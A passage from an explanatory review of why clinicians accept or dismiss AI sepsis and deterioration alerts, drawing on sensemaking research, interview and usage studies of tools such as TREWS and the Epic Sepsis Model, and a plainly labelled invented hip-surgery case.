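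The closest parallel to dismissing a risk alert comes from a series of experiments in which Gorman asked people to discover a hidden rule. When Gorman told them that any result had a 20% chance of being wrong, they often assumed that the results contradicting their hypothesis were the wrong ones. Most sepsis alerts are false, so a doctor who wants to reject one can always say that it is probably wrong, which is a much better excuse than Gorman's participants had.

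Chinn and Brewer also write that people change their minds more readily when a rival theory is available, and that in the history of science they have often needed a series of anomalies that the rival explains better. An alert that names sepsis supplies a rival theory, but a general deterioration score does not. Without reasons, either kind of alert gives the doctor only a single anomaly and doesn't show that a rival diagnosis explains anything better than the current one.

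The comparison with science is limited because a doctor's opinion of a patient should be easier to change than a student's ideas about electricity. Chinn and Brewer argue that people defend a belief more strongly when it has a lot of evidence behind it and helps to explain many other things. The student's ideas may have developed over years, while the doctor may have formed the opinion ten minutes ago. However, that opinion may rest on a much older belief, such as that patients with a fast pulse after surgery are usually in pain, which the doctor will have seen confirmed in many earlier patients.

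### A constructed case: two days after hip surgery

In this invented case, a 74-year-old woman had a hip replacement two days ago. She takes a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart, for high blood pressure. An hour ago she walked a few steps with a physiotherapist, and she now rates her pain at 7 out of 10. Her pulse is 102, slightly fast. Her temperature is 36.9 °C, her blood pressure is 124/72, and she is breathing 18 times a minute. The message "Sepsis risk above threshold" appears in her record, with no reasons listed.

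The first doctor to see the alert has worked on orthopaedic wards for 20 years and has firm expectations of how the second day after a hip replacement usually goes. Patients get out of bed, which hurts and raises their pulse for a while. This woman fits that pattern well. The doctor had noticed her raised pulse before the alert appeared, had attributed it to pain and was about to prescribe a stronger painkiller.

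The doctor looks for what set off the alert and finds only one abnormal reading, the pulse, which the doctor has already attributed to pain. As far as the doctor can tell, the pulse triggered the alert because the model had no record of the pain. In Chinn and Brewer's terms, the doctor has reinterpreted the pulse and rejected the alert. With nothing left to explain, the doctor has no reason to look at the drug chart or check whether anyone has examined the wound since the morning. The doctor prescribes the painkiller as planned and closes the alert.

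Suppose that the doctor on duty qualified three months ago. This doctor's illness script for sepsis comes from a textbook and describes a patient with a high fever, a racing pulse, low blood pressure and confusion. The doctor compares the woman with that description. She has no fever, her blood pressure is normal, and she is chatting to her neighbour. Her pulse is only a little fast. The doctor isn't sure why it is fast, but the woman doesn't look like the textbook case, so the doctor closes the alert.

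The hospital's records would show two identical dismissals, but under the data/frame theory, the experienced doctor preserved a frame, while the inexperienced doctor tried the frame that the alert suggested and could not make it fit. The inexperienced doctor's dismissal is also much less certain. With so little reason to doubt the alert, that doctor might easily have followed it, or asked a senior colleague, who would probably have said that it was pain.

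### Anaesthetists and the blocked tube

The best evidence that doctors can hold on to a wrong diagnosis as contrary signs accumulate comes from a simulation that did not involve AI. Jenny Rudolph, a researcher in medical simulation, observed 39 advanced anaesthesia trainees as each dealt with a crisis in a mock operating theatre. In the scenario, described in *The Dynamics of Diagnosing* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2008), a computer-controlled mannequin represents a 29-year-old woman who urgently needs her appendix removed. The trainee takes over the anaesthetic and soon sees her blood oxygen falling. The signs could suggest an asthma attack, a collapsed lung or too little muscle relaxant, but some evidence contradicts each of these. Only a plug of mucus partly blocking the breathing tube fits all the evidence, and treating any other condition produces no lasting improvement.

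Rudolph sorted the trainees into four groups by how they went about the problem. Apart from the first two columns, the figures are averages.

| Group | Trainees | Cleared the airway | Diagnoses considered | Times they considered their favourite diagnosis | Treatment steps tried for a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Fixated | 11 | 0 | 3.8 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
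| Vagabonding | 17 | 0 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 1.5 |
| Adaptive | 9 | 7 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 3.6 |

The fixated trainees quickly found a plausible diagnosis and kept returning to it, even though they considered almost four diagnoses on average. Most repeated one treatment over and over. *Modeling the Dynamics of Time-pressured Diagnostic Sensemaking* (2007), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, reports that the trainees gradually came to interpret the results as support for their diagnosis. Rudolph's dissertation reporting the experiment, *Into the big muddy and out again*, attributes failures in such crises to limits in reflection and communication, not to weak technical knowledge.

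Morrison and colleagues turned these observations into a computer model of how fixation develops. In the model, the more plausible a diagnosis seems, the less weight the doctor gives to new information. That information then does little to make the diagnosis less plausible, so the doctor's confidence keeps growing. The researchers concede that earlier studies do not establish how steeply attention falls as confidence rises, so they tried several possibilities, from bold doctors to cautious ones. If the model is right, a sepsis alert should be more likely to be acted on if it arrives while the doctor is still considering the fast pulse than after three hours of treating pain.

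But jumping from one diagnosis to another without testing any of them properly was a more common way to fail than fixation. Seventeen trainees did this, and they fared no better than the 11 who fixated. The successful trainees stuck with a diagnosis long enough to work through its treatment steps, then moved on when those steps failed. *From the Archives*, a later summary of the research, describes confirmation bias as helpful to problem solving. An alert that always persuaded busy doctors to drop their working diagnosis might therefore lead to a different kind of error.

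The experiment also differs from a sepsis alert because every trainee could see on the monitor that the patient's oxygen was falling, and the difficulty was finding the cause. The doctor in the hip surgery case doubts that the patient has a serious problem at all. Rudolph's findings show that doctors can misread evidence to keep a diagnosis, but not how often this happens when the evidence is a risk score and the patient looks well.

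### What clinicians report about disagreement

Four interview studies asked clinicians more directly about scores and predictions. The strongest support for the view comes from Rahman and colleagues' interviews with 14 intensive-care staff, seven doctors and seven nurses. Twelve of the 14 said at some point that they trusted a tool more when it agreed with their own thinking. One senior doctor, comparing two explanations of the same alert, preferred the one that "fits with my ground truth".

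The figure of 12 out of 14 measures how common the opinion was, not how strongly it affects decisions, because Rahman and colleagues counted everyone who raised a point at least once, however briefly. All the predictions in the interviews were correct, and the researchers call for studies in which a tool makes a plausible prediction that conflicts with what clinicians expect. Some participants also described disagreement with the tool as a reason to think again. A senior doctor said that a plausible explanation would oblige them to reconsider, and a senior nurse said they would "probably always" take a warning seriously, even if the explanation was poor.

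The clearest examples of clinicians explaining a score away come from general practice. In *How decontextualised risk information affects clinicians' understanding of risk and uncertainty*, Burns, Shephard and colleagues (2025) asked nine British GPs to think aloud through three written cases, each suggesting a fairly harmless diagnosis. Once the GP had made a plan, the interviewer added a result the GP had not asked for, which pointed to something dangerous. The three results were a raised NEWS2 score (which combines a patient's vital signs) for sepsis, a blood test for clots in the lung, and a lung cancer risk score.

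One GP looked at the separate readings behind the sepsis score and reasoned that none was far from normal, and that the patient might always have slightly low blood pressure and a slightly fast pulse. The experienced doctor in the hip surgery case reasons in much the same way. Another GP rejected the score because they doubted that anyone had validated it for general practice. A third attributed the signs that suggested lung cancer to other causes, including the patient's severe lung disease.

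Yet the same study contains some of the best evidence against a simple version of this view. The GP who had analysed the sepsis score also spoke of a sinking heart, because a doctor who has seen such a result has to discuss it and probably act on it. Another said, "We can't ignore it," and called the resulting tests and referrals defensive medicine that "feels awful". Several worried about having to justify overriding the score if the patient turned out to be seriously ill. These GPs could act on a score that didn't fit their diagnosis because it was now in the patient's record. Doctors who follow an alert may therefore do so only because they are afraid to dismiss it.

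The study's design also prevented GPs from delaying a decision. In pilot interviews, GPs often chose to wait or repeat a test, which Chinn and Brewer would call holding the data in abeyance. Burns and colleagues therefore chose illnesses so urgent that the GPs had to act on the result or disregard it. Doctors on a hospital ward can ask a nurse to repeat the observations in an hour, so they may openly disagree with a score less often than these interviews suggest.

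Clinicians can also become more interested in an alert's reasons when it disagrees with their own judgement. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, showed a mock-up of an AI tool to 16 people who provide HIV care in South Carolina, including four physicians, two nurse practitioners and three pharmacists. The tool displayed the risk that a patient's treatment would stop controlling the virus. Participants first looked at the results they normally use, the amount of virus in the blood and the count of CD4 immune cells, and compared the tool's risk level with their own judgement. Wu and colleagues report that participants wanted reasons mainly when the two differed. One participant said they would open the explanation if the tool showed a high risk and they thought it was moderate or low, but probably wouldn't if the two matched.

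If clinicians behave like this in practice, an alert that conflicts with their expectations may get more attention than one that matches them. But the researchers quote only that one participant on the point, and the mock-up used three invented patients with risk levels that no model had calculated. Opening an explanation is also easy in an interview, but a doctor with 20 other patients may not do it.

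The fourth study suggests that clinicians sometimes don't consider a score at all, so it can't conflict with their expectations. *Clinician perspectives on how situational context and augmented intelligence design features* (2024) describes interviews with 12 clinicians who worked through simulated sepsis cases in a mock electronic record. The record displayed an early warning score, but the clinicians relied on the clinical data and did not mention the score when they first analysed a case. They discussed it in later cases only after the interviewers had prompted them to comment on it. They were unsure how to interpret or apply it, and wanted to know how its developers had built and validated it.

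These clinicians may have ignored the score because it added nothing to their frame, which would support the view. They may also not have known what to do with it, which could happen even if the score didn't conflict with their diagnosis. A clinician who doesn't know whether a score of 60 is alarming can't tell whether it contradicts the diagnosis.

### Was the poor fit really the reason?

The four studies involved 51 clinicians in total, none of whom was responding to an alert about a real patient. What they said still shows which reasons clinicians regard as good. But since "it didn't fit the patient" is a respectable reason for dismissing an alert, a doctor who dismissed one because the ward was busy, or because the last ten were wrong, might honestly remember making a clinical judgement.

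Karl Weick, an organisational theorist who wrote about sensemaking before Klein did, gives a reason to expect this. *Sensible AI* (Kaur, Adar and colleagues, 2022) applies his ideas to explanations of AI. Weick argued that people make sense of events by looking back on them, starting from what they know now. When several accounts of the past are possible, they tend to choose the most plausible story about what caused the outcome. A doctor who knows that the hip patient went home well will find it easy to remember why the alert made no sense. If the patient had gone to intensive care, the same doctor might remember having been uneasy from the start.

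Think-aloud studies reduce this problem because participants give their reasons as they make decisions. Burns and colleagues also had the GPs state a diagnosis and a plan before they saw the risk result. But every result conflicted with the GP's diagnosis. Without cases in which the two agreed, the study can't show how much difference the conflict made.

The view can also lead to circular reasoning, because a supporter can say after the fact that any alert a doctor dismissed did not fit the doctor's expectations and any alert the doctor acted on fit well enough. To avoid this, researchers would have to record each doctor's working diagnosis first, then randomly assign doctors to see an alert that either agrees or conflicts with it. Both groups would get the same information about the tool's accuracy. If the view is right, doctors shown a conflicting alert should dismiss it more often. None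 of the four interview studies made this comparison.

Even that result would need careful interpretation, because an alert that doesn't fit what an experienced doctor sees is also more likely to be false. The doctor may have good evidence that sepsis is improbable in this patient. A doctor may therefore dismiss the alert either to defend a frame or after weighing the odds sensibly. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to know whether the doctor would respond to evidence that should change the odds.

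### Plausible accounts can be wrong

Weick's work suggests why it is risky for clinicians to treat agreement with their own reasoning as a sign of quality in an AI tool. As Kaur and colleagues summarise it, people trying to understand a situation rarely achieve accuracy and don't usually need it. They have too much information to take in, must often act before they can check their impressions, and discover only afterwards whether those impressions were right. So they settle for a good story, one that fits the facts they have noticed and agrees with past experience.

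"She has just walked on a new hip and it hurts" is a good story by this standard because it explains the fast pulse, other doctors on the ward would accept it, and it gives the doctor a next step. But a story can meet this standard and still be false. This one sounds plausible partly because it was true of earlier patients, and it would sound just as convincing about a patient in the early stages of sepsis.

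The same weakness can lead doctors to accept alerts that they should dismiss. Kaur and colleagues imagine a radiologist using an AI system that detects COVID-19 on chest X-rays and highlights the areas that influenced its answer. They base the example on research that found such a system relied partly on markings related to how the X-ray was taken, not to disease. If some of the highlighted areas are in the lungs, the radiologist may find the result plausible and accept it. If others are at the edges of the image, the radiologist may assume that the patient coughed and moved. Kaur and colleagues expect that people who have a plausible explanation will not look for a more accurate one. The radiologist example only illustrates this claim, which they did not test.

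A hospital could get doctors to accept more risk alerts by making the alerts fit their expectations, without making any alert more accurate. For example, a sepsis alert for an elderly woman with a fever, a fast pulse and new confusion would match almost any doctor's idea of sepsis, but she might have influenza instead.

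## The view that a proven record matters more than an explanation

Doctors prescribe paracetamol although researchers still disagree about exactly how it relieves pain, and they rely on blood tests whose chemistry few of them could describe. They know from trials and experience what to expect. According to the second view of dismissal, clinicians treat AI alerts the same way. They will act on an alert they can't explain once they know how the tool behaves, and they dismiss alerts mainly when they lack that knowledge or when the tool has performed poorly for them. On this view, their mental model of the tool matters more than their mental model of the disease. Rahman and colleagues similarly conclude that a tool's usefulness in practice gradually outweighs its explanations.

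### Twenty clinicians who used TREWS

Much of the support for this view comes from research on the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a machine-learning sepsis tool developed at Johns Hopkins University. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses at a 285-bed community hospital between October 2018 and April 2019. All had used TREWS for at least six months, so they were describing alerts on their own patients rather than a mock-up.

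When TREWS flags a patient, an icon appears in the clinician's patient list without interrupting other work. The doctor can open a page to confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more information arrives. The hospital's previous alert was a pop-up based on fixed rules, and all 20 clinicians preferred TREWS. One physician called the old alert "irritating" because it kept prompting doctors to order another lactate test, even after a doctor had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis.

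The clinicians liked TREWS without knowing how it worked. Most could not say how it differed from the old rules, except that it considered more measurements. Some thought it checked whether readings had crossed fixed limits, but the model had learned combinations of signs from past patients. A few were curious to learn more, but the group did not think understanding the system's logic in a particular case would change their decisions. One physician said that just knowing it was a machine-learning tool "will be more than enough".

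Clinicians learned about TREWS by watching what it did in different situations and with different types of patients. Many used it because a colleague or head of department had recommended it, or because they had seen how the developers built and tested it. One emergency physician wanted to know whether the patients in the validation study looked like "the patients that I'm treating". Clinicians also valued being able to question the team that installed TREWS and to adjust its sensitivity for their own patients.

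Physicians still said they would follow their own judgement if they disagreed with an alert, though it might bring another diagnosis to mind. "[The system] can't help you with what it can't see," one said. Doctors and nurses described TREWS as a second pair of eyes, and in the emergency department it helped them decide whom to see next. They may have asked for so little explanation partly because an alert needs less justification when it only prompts a doctor to check on a patient than when it has to settle a diagnosis.

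The interviews are weaker evidence about unexplained predictions than they appear, because TREWS did give reasons. Its page listed the measurements in the model and starred the most important ones. To choose them, the software replaced the patient's values one at a time with the population average and recalculated the risk. If replacing a high lactate lowered the risk from 40% to 25%, for example, while replacing the temperature lowered it only to 38%, lactate ranked higher. Henry and colleagues report that clinicians had little time to explore such features, but the patient's lactate and blood pressure were still one click away. The clinicians did not want an account of the calculation, but they might not have acted on a score alone.

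Some of the researchers also had a financial interest in the tool. Suchi Saria, who worked on both this study and the larger one below, is the founder and chief executive of Bayesian Health, the company behind TREWS (Diagnostics World News, 2025). According to the larger study's declaration of interests, Saria and the university hold equity in the company, and Katharine Henry, Saria and the university are entitled to a share of revenue under a licence. The university reviewed and approved the arrangement. The interviewers were research assistants who already knew the system, and clinicians with strong complaints may have been less willing to share them.

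### What the usage figures count

*Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) counted how clinicians at five hospitals responded to the tool over two years. In the table, "evaluated" means a doctor or advanced practice provider recorded a judgement on the TREWS page, and "confirmed" means they recorded that the patient had sepsis.

| | Number | Share |
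|---|---|---|
| Hospital visits screened | 469,419 | |
| Visits with an alert | 31,591 | 6.7% of visits |
| Alerts evaluated | 28,243 | 89% of alerts |
| Alerts confirmed | 10,644 | 38% of evaluated alerts |
| Confirmed alerts that met the researchers' later definition of sepsis | 5,388 | 51% of confirmed alerts |

An evaluation rate of 89% is very high compared with the earlier systems Henry and colleagues cite, in which clinicians responded to between 6% and 45% of alerts. The 38% confirmation rate records what clinicians believed, not the tool's positive predictive value. The researchers later applied their own definition of sepsis, and 8,033 of the flagged patients met it, or about 25% of alerts. About half of the confirmed alerts were for patients who did not meet it. Some of those patients may have had sepsis that the definition missed, and in other cases the doctor may have agreed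 with a false alert.

The dismissals are also hard to interpret, because the data can't distinguish doctors who examined the patient first from those who didn't.

The study offers some direct support for the view. When patients had sepsis and were not yet on antibiotics, clinicians who had recently dealt with a TREWS alert were 22% more likely to evaluate a new one within three hours. They were also less likely to dismiss a correct alert. Familiarity may have built trust, but Henry and colleagues acknowledge that some people adopt new tools more readily than others, and those people would have had more recent contact with TREWS anyway. More exposure was not always better, since clinicians were less likely to evaluate an alert when their unit had received many in the previous 24 hours.

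### Early warnings and warnings a doctor can check

The version of TREWS in the interview study sent an alert only after a patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction. The developers chose this design after early feedback from clinicians and the hospital's quality and safety team. By the time the icon appeared, a doctor could usually find something to check, such as low blood pressure or a worsening kidney test. Henry and colleagues think the delay probably helped clinicians trust and accept the system.

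This complicates the view. Clinicians may have acted on TREWS alerts because they trusted the tool's record, or because nearly every alert came with evidence that matched their idea of sepsis. The hip-replacement patient in the previous section had normal blood pressure and was chatting to her neighbour. A tool that waited for organ dysfunction would probably not have flagged her, so her doctors would have had no strange alert to dismiss.

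The data from the five hospitals suggest that both explanations are partly right. The absence of key sepsis symptoms had no clear effect on whether clinicians evaluated an alert promptly. Once they did, though, they were more likely to dismiss a correct alert if those symptoms were missing. Clinicians may have opened the alert because they trusted the tool, then decided what to do based partly on how well the alert fit the patient.

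Designers therefore have to choose between alerting early and alerting when clinicians can easily confirm the problem. If a patient's blood pressure will fall at six in the evening, an alert at noon leaves six hours for treatment, but the doctor who comes to the bedside may find nothing wrong. An alert at six is easy to confirm, but a nurse taking routine observations might have noticed the fall just as soon. Henry and colleagues asked clinicians what would convince them to act before symptoms appeared. Some suggested evidence from clinical trials, and others said they would need to see a patient develop sepsis after someone had dismissed the alert.

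Duke University Hospital chose earlier warnings with its Sepsis Watch model, which estimates whether an emergency patient will meet the criteria for sepsis within the next four hours but gives no reasons. Rapid response nurses monitor the results on a tablet and telephone the emergency physician about high-risk patients. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, 2020) reports interviews with eight of these nurses and seven of the physicians. One nurse said that physicians often saw stable vital signs and decided not to treat, even though the aim was to catch patients before they became unstable. Physicians asked why a patient who didn't look septic was high-risk, and the nurses couldn't tell them. Some nurses waited for more results before calling, which used up part of the time the early warning had gained. Still, physicians who distrusted a warning reported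 watching the patient more closely or ordering tests sooner.

A warning can also be easy to check because it repeats what the doctor already suspects. One Duke physician complained that ordering blood cultures reliably brought a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, describes a similar weakness in the Epic Sepsis Model. The model's reported score for identifying high-risk patients fell from 87% to 53% when researchers used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Wong and colleagues found that the second version, unlike the first, still performed moderately well when they compared it with clinicians' own recognition of sepsis. Its median warning time ranged from 1.9 to 10.2 hours, depending on the hospital.

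A model can also earn a good record by alerting rarely. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* reports a live test, on 2,625 patients, of a model designed to avoid unnecessary alerts. Its most urgent alert was correct 60% of the time, compared with 16% for a NEWS2 score of 7 or more. But it caught only 14% of deteriorations, while NEWS2 caught 38%, and most of its alerts came in the 24 hours before the event. Clinicians on that ward would have good reason to believe an urgent alert, but they could not assume that a patient without one was stable.

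Better displays may make early warnings easier to verify. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) studied kidney specialists and obstetric clinicians using a tool that let them click on a point in time and see the patient's main readings. The researchers concluded that clinicians built trust by checking the tool's output against these readings. A display like this can help a doctor notice a slow trend, though it can't show a symptom that hasn't appeared yet.

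### Whose record counts

Researchers in Toronto interviewed 16 people, including ten physicians, three nurses and two respiratory therapists, to learn what clinicians want to know about a model. The interviews centred on an invented patient, a four-month-old on a ventilator after heart surgery. The baby had trisomy 18, a chromosomal condition that can disturb breathing. Participants first made a plan. They then learned that a simulated model gave the baby a 60% chance of managing for 48 hours without a breathing tube, and they looked at seven displays about the model and its prediction.

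Participants most consistently asked for the model's past performance on patients in their own unit. Regulatory approval reassured them only a little. Several expected their own experience with the model to convince them more than published accuracy figures, because they would learn what kinds of mistakes it tended to make. Nearly all wanted to know how the model had arrived at its prediction, but many seemed to ask out of curiosity. One experienced physician observed that medicine has long used things that work before anyone understands them. Other participants refused to accept a model that gave no reasons.

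The researchers treat the model's record as one of several considerations in a good decision. They say a clinician should also consider what is medically known about the condition, how that knowledge applies to this patient, what the family wants, and which of these things the model can take into account. Nearly all participants thought the prediction was broadly reasonable, but they decided to leave the tube in because more could be done to prepare the baby before removing it.

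The interviews also showed a danger in trusting a tool. Two of the displays contradicted each other about how much the trisomy affected the baby's risk, and many participants didn't notice. When they learned of the conflict, some assumed the model was drawing on information they lacked, while others began to doubt it. Neither clinical experience nor knowledge of machine learning clearly predicted which reaction a participant would have. The first reaction could easily lead to over-reliance, because someone who thinks this way can excuse almost any error.

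Clinicians elsewhere also ask for local proof. A senior cardiologist quoted in *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* would not fully trust an AI tool until it had proved safe for the hospital's own patients. This is sensible, because a tool that works in one hospital doesn't always work in another. In *Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock*, Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues (2022) report problems with the patient group, the model's inputs and the definition of the outcome when they tried to use TREWScore, an earlier score from Johns Hopkins, in a different setting. The developers of TREWS set the threshold separately at each hospital, aiming to catch 80% of sepsis cases in that hospital's past data, and ran the alert in the background before clinicians saw it.

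Local preparation may explain some of TREWS's success. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* credits clinicians' involvement in the design for much of the tool's advantage over the Epic model, including the lower sepsis mortality reported in an observational study. It acknowledges that the two systems also differ in their training data, targets and institutional support.

### How trust changes over months of use

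If clinicians learn to trust a tool from its record, their trust should depend on the results they see. At Duke, the nurses' trust grew as predictions came true. One noticed that patients Sepsis Watch had flagged in the emergency department later arrived in the nurse's own intensive care unit. The project team also sent the nurses data on the program's success. The emergency physicians were less impressed. They remembered false alarms and patients the tool had missed, and several asked to hear about cases it had caught that they had missed. Emergency physicians often hand patients over before the diagnosis is certain, so they may notice the tool's interruptions more easily than its successes. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because three of the eight nurses had helped develop the program, compared with one of the seven physicians.

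Early errors can have a lasting effect on whether clinicians use a tool. Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology*, conducted 43 interviews at a Brisbane hospital, from a year before it introduced an AI tool for chest CT scans until a year after. The tool marks possible abnormalities for radiologists to check. Before it arrived, one registrar thought it would be "almost negligent not to look at it". During the eight-week rollout, false positives and unnecessary images reduced this goodwill. A year later, some radiologists used the tool as a second check after reading the scan themselves, and others ignored it. One consultant complained that it had circled faecal matter in the bowel.

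Naicker and colleagues conclude that early mistrust persisted even after the tool improved, and they recommend running such systems silently first. But radiologists still reported accuracy problems a year on, so some of their mistrust may have been a fair judgement of the current tool rather than a memory of the old one. Most participants gave only one interview, so the study mainly compares different people at different stages.

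The largest rise in use was at 16 private clinics in Kenya, where clinicians could press a button to have a language model comment on their notes. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that clinicians went from using it in 4% of visits to 47% over eight months in 2024. Those interviewed said their confidence had grown with time. This fits the view, but the clinicians chose when to ask for advice, often in difficult cases, and the tool gave them written suggestions they could assess. An unexplained alert appears without being requested and gives clinicians much less to assess.

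### The reply from those who stress fit

A record describes a group of patients, and the doctor has to treat one of them. Suppose the doctor caring for the woman with the new hip knows that a quarter of the ward's sepsis alerts are correct. That is a good reason to examine her and measure her lactate. But the doctor still doesn't know whether to suspect the wound, the lungs or the bladder, or whether the model reacted to a pulse raised by pain. The overall figure also doesn't show how well the tool works in patients who have just had surgery. The tool could be right about most emergency patients and wrong about most people two days after an operation.

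The comparison with drugs and blood tests is also imperfect. A doctor usually chooses a drug after deciding what is wrong, whereas an alert is meant to make the doctor reconsider what is wrong. A blood test measures something specific, but a deterioration score doesn't point to a particular organ or disease. A raised troponin, for instance, points to damaged heart muscle even if the doctor has forgotten how the laboratory detects it.

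Many clinicians say they want to understand an AI tool's outputs as well as know that they are accurate. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 survey of 57 respondents in acute care, 79% agreed that understanding AI outputs increases their trust. Three-quarters said they would trust AI at least somewhat for stable ward patients, but only 44% said so for critically ill patients in intensive care. *Bridging the Gap*, a 2025 review, summarises interviews in which 17 clinicians said both understanding and accuracy affected their trust in a deterioration tool. Physicians may also underrate explanations they have rarely used. In the experiment in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, physicians considered explanations more important after seeing some, while nurses' opinions did not change.

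These statements are mostly about trust, which is easier to measure than action. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 57 studies, found that 28 reported greater trust, confidence or willingness to use a system, but only 11 documented positive changes in what clinicians did. It lists clear explanations and performance feedback among the factors that strengthened trust.

People who value a proven record over an explanation can answer that the alert doesn't need to identify what is wrong, because the doctor can find out by examining the patient. The physicians who used TREWS described doing this. Examining the patient works well when there are already signs of organ dysfunction. If the alert comes hours before those signs appear, the examination may be normal, and the doctor has only the tool's record to help decide whether to keep looking.

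## The view that dismissing an alert is often sound judgement

According to the third view, most dismissals need no remedy. The doctor may already have recognised the problem, may have noticed something the model has no data on, or may have found that the alert changes the odds very little. Under the first two views, hospitals should reduce dismissals, either by making alerts fit what clinicians know or by building a better track record for the tool.

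Most sepsis alerts are false, so a clinician who dismisses one is usually right. But a doctor who closed every alert unread would also be right most of the time, so being right doesn't make the decision sound. Those who think dismissal is often sound judgement have to show that clinicians dismiss alerts for reasons connected with the patient.

### Alerts about problems clinicians already know of

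Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, interviewed five physicians and a nurse who had used Epic's sepsis tool. All six had come to ignore it. The physicians complained that it was late. Emergency doctors often have to decide about sepsis when they first meet a patient, before the record contains the results the tool needs. One physician estimated that a department relying on the tool would be "three to four hours behind" its own doctors. Two interviewees described it as common for a doctor to diagnose sepsis, order tests and antibiotics, and then receive an alert suggesting sepsis. Staff still had to respond to the alert, for instance by choosing "treatments already initiated". Dismissing such an alert does the patient no harm, because treatment has already begun.

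Some of the clinicians' other reasons are harder to defend. Five of the six ignored the score partly because they didn't know how to act on a high or low one. One doubted that a score of 90% instead of 10% would change their decision, although a reliable 90% should worry any doctor who hasn't yet considered sepsis. The same person said they would think about sepsis if the tool simply suggested it. Zhang and colleagues recruited the participants through their own contacts, so the group may not be typical even of that tool's users.

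Ginestra and colleagues surveyed clinicians about alerts on their own patients within six hours of each alert. *Clinician perception of the effectiveness of an automated early warning system*, a conference report of the survey, covers 247 alerts from a machine-learning sepsis tool. Nurses answered the survey for 132 of the alerts, and doctors and other prescribers for 83. Only 10% of the prescribers had found anything new after the alert, and 64% said it had not changed their view of the patient's sepsis risk. As in the full 2019 results quoted earlier, few said it had changed the patient's management. Clinicians who found the alerts unhelpful complained that irrelevant findings, or abnormalities the staff already knew about, had triggered them.

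The nurses answered differently, with 20% saying they had found something new, so an alert that repeats what the doctor knows may still inform the nurse. Some prescribers also seem to have changed their minds, as the share who found the alert helpful rose from 13% at six hours to 33% at 48 hours. But only 30 prescribers answered the second survey, and those with a memorable case may have been more likely to reply.

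Tools for conditions other than sepsis can also give redundant alerts. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes BioButton, a chest sensor that UC Davis Health tried for about a year on a bone marrow transplant unit. The hospital dropped it because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there and a union representative who had questioned the device from the start, said nurses were noticing the really sick patients much faster than the sensor did.

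### Models that learn from clinicians' suspicions

A model can repeat what doctors already think because it learns partly from their actions. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, distinguish measurements of the patient's body from records of clinicians' decisions. A lactate result is a measurement, but an unplanned order for a lactate test shows that a clinician was worried. That worry can be more informative than the test result. In earlier research they cite, patients with abnormal white blood cell counts were more likely to survive three years than patients with normal counts from tests done at an unusual time.

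Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues trained a model on billing data from 42.9 million American hospital admissions to find out how much it could predict from clinicians' actions alone. The data showed which tests, drugs and procedures each patient received on the first day, but no test results or vital signs. AUROC, their measure of performance, is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Their model scored 0.89 for predicting death in hospital, compared with 0.95 for the best published model with access to full records.

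The two models used data from different patients and hospitals, so the result doesn't prove that full-record models make no use of measurements. But it does mean that a high AUROC is poor evidence that a model has detected something clinicians missed. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also describe how such a model could be misleading. For example, a doctor might suspect a dangerous condition, order a test and rule the condition out when the result is normal. The model may still rate the patient as high-risk because the test was ordered, and the doctor would then have good reason to dismiss the alert.

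In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) looked for this problem in the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which used antibiotics as an input. They examined 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. Kamran and colleagues took the first of these orders as a sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, then calculated the model's accuracy at three stages.

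| Predictions included | AUROC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of alerts that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, patients with an alert were no more likely to develop sepsis than patients in general, so a doctor who dismissed an alert at that stage lost no information.

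The model's use of clinicians' actions probably explains only part of the fall, since there is less data of every kind early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any orders, and its AUROC also fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the second and third stages. The orders are also an imperfect sign of suspicion, since a doctor may measure lactate without suspecting sepsis.

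The second version of Epic's model is much less redundant. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, the model's AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.90 at the four health systems. The median lead of its correct alerts over that order ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across the systems, although about a quarter of those at Oregon Health & Science University gave almost no lead. More than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025. Clinicians had good reason to learn to ignore the first version, but the same habit could be a mistake after their hospital installs the second.

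### Information at the bedside

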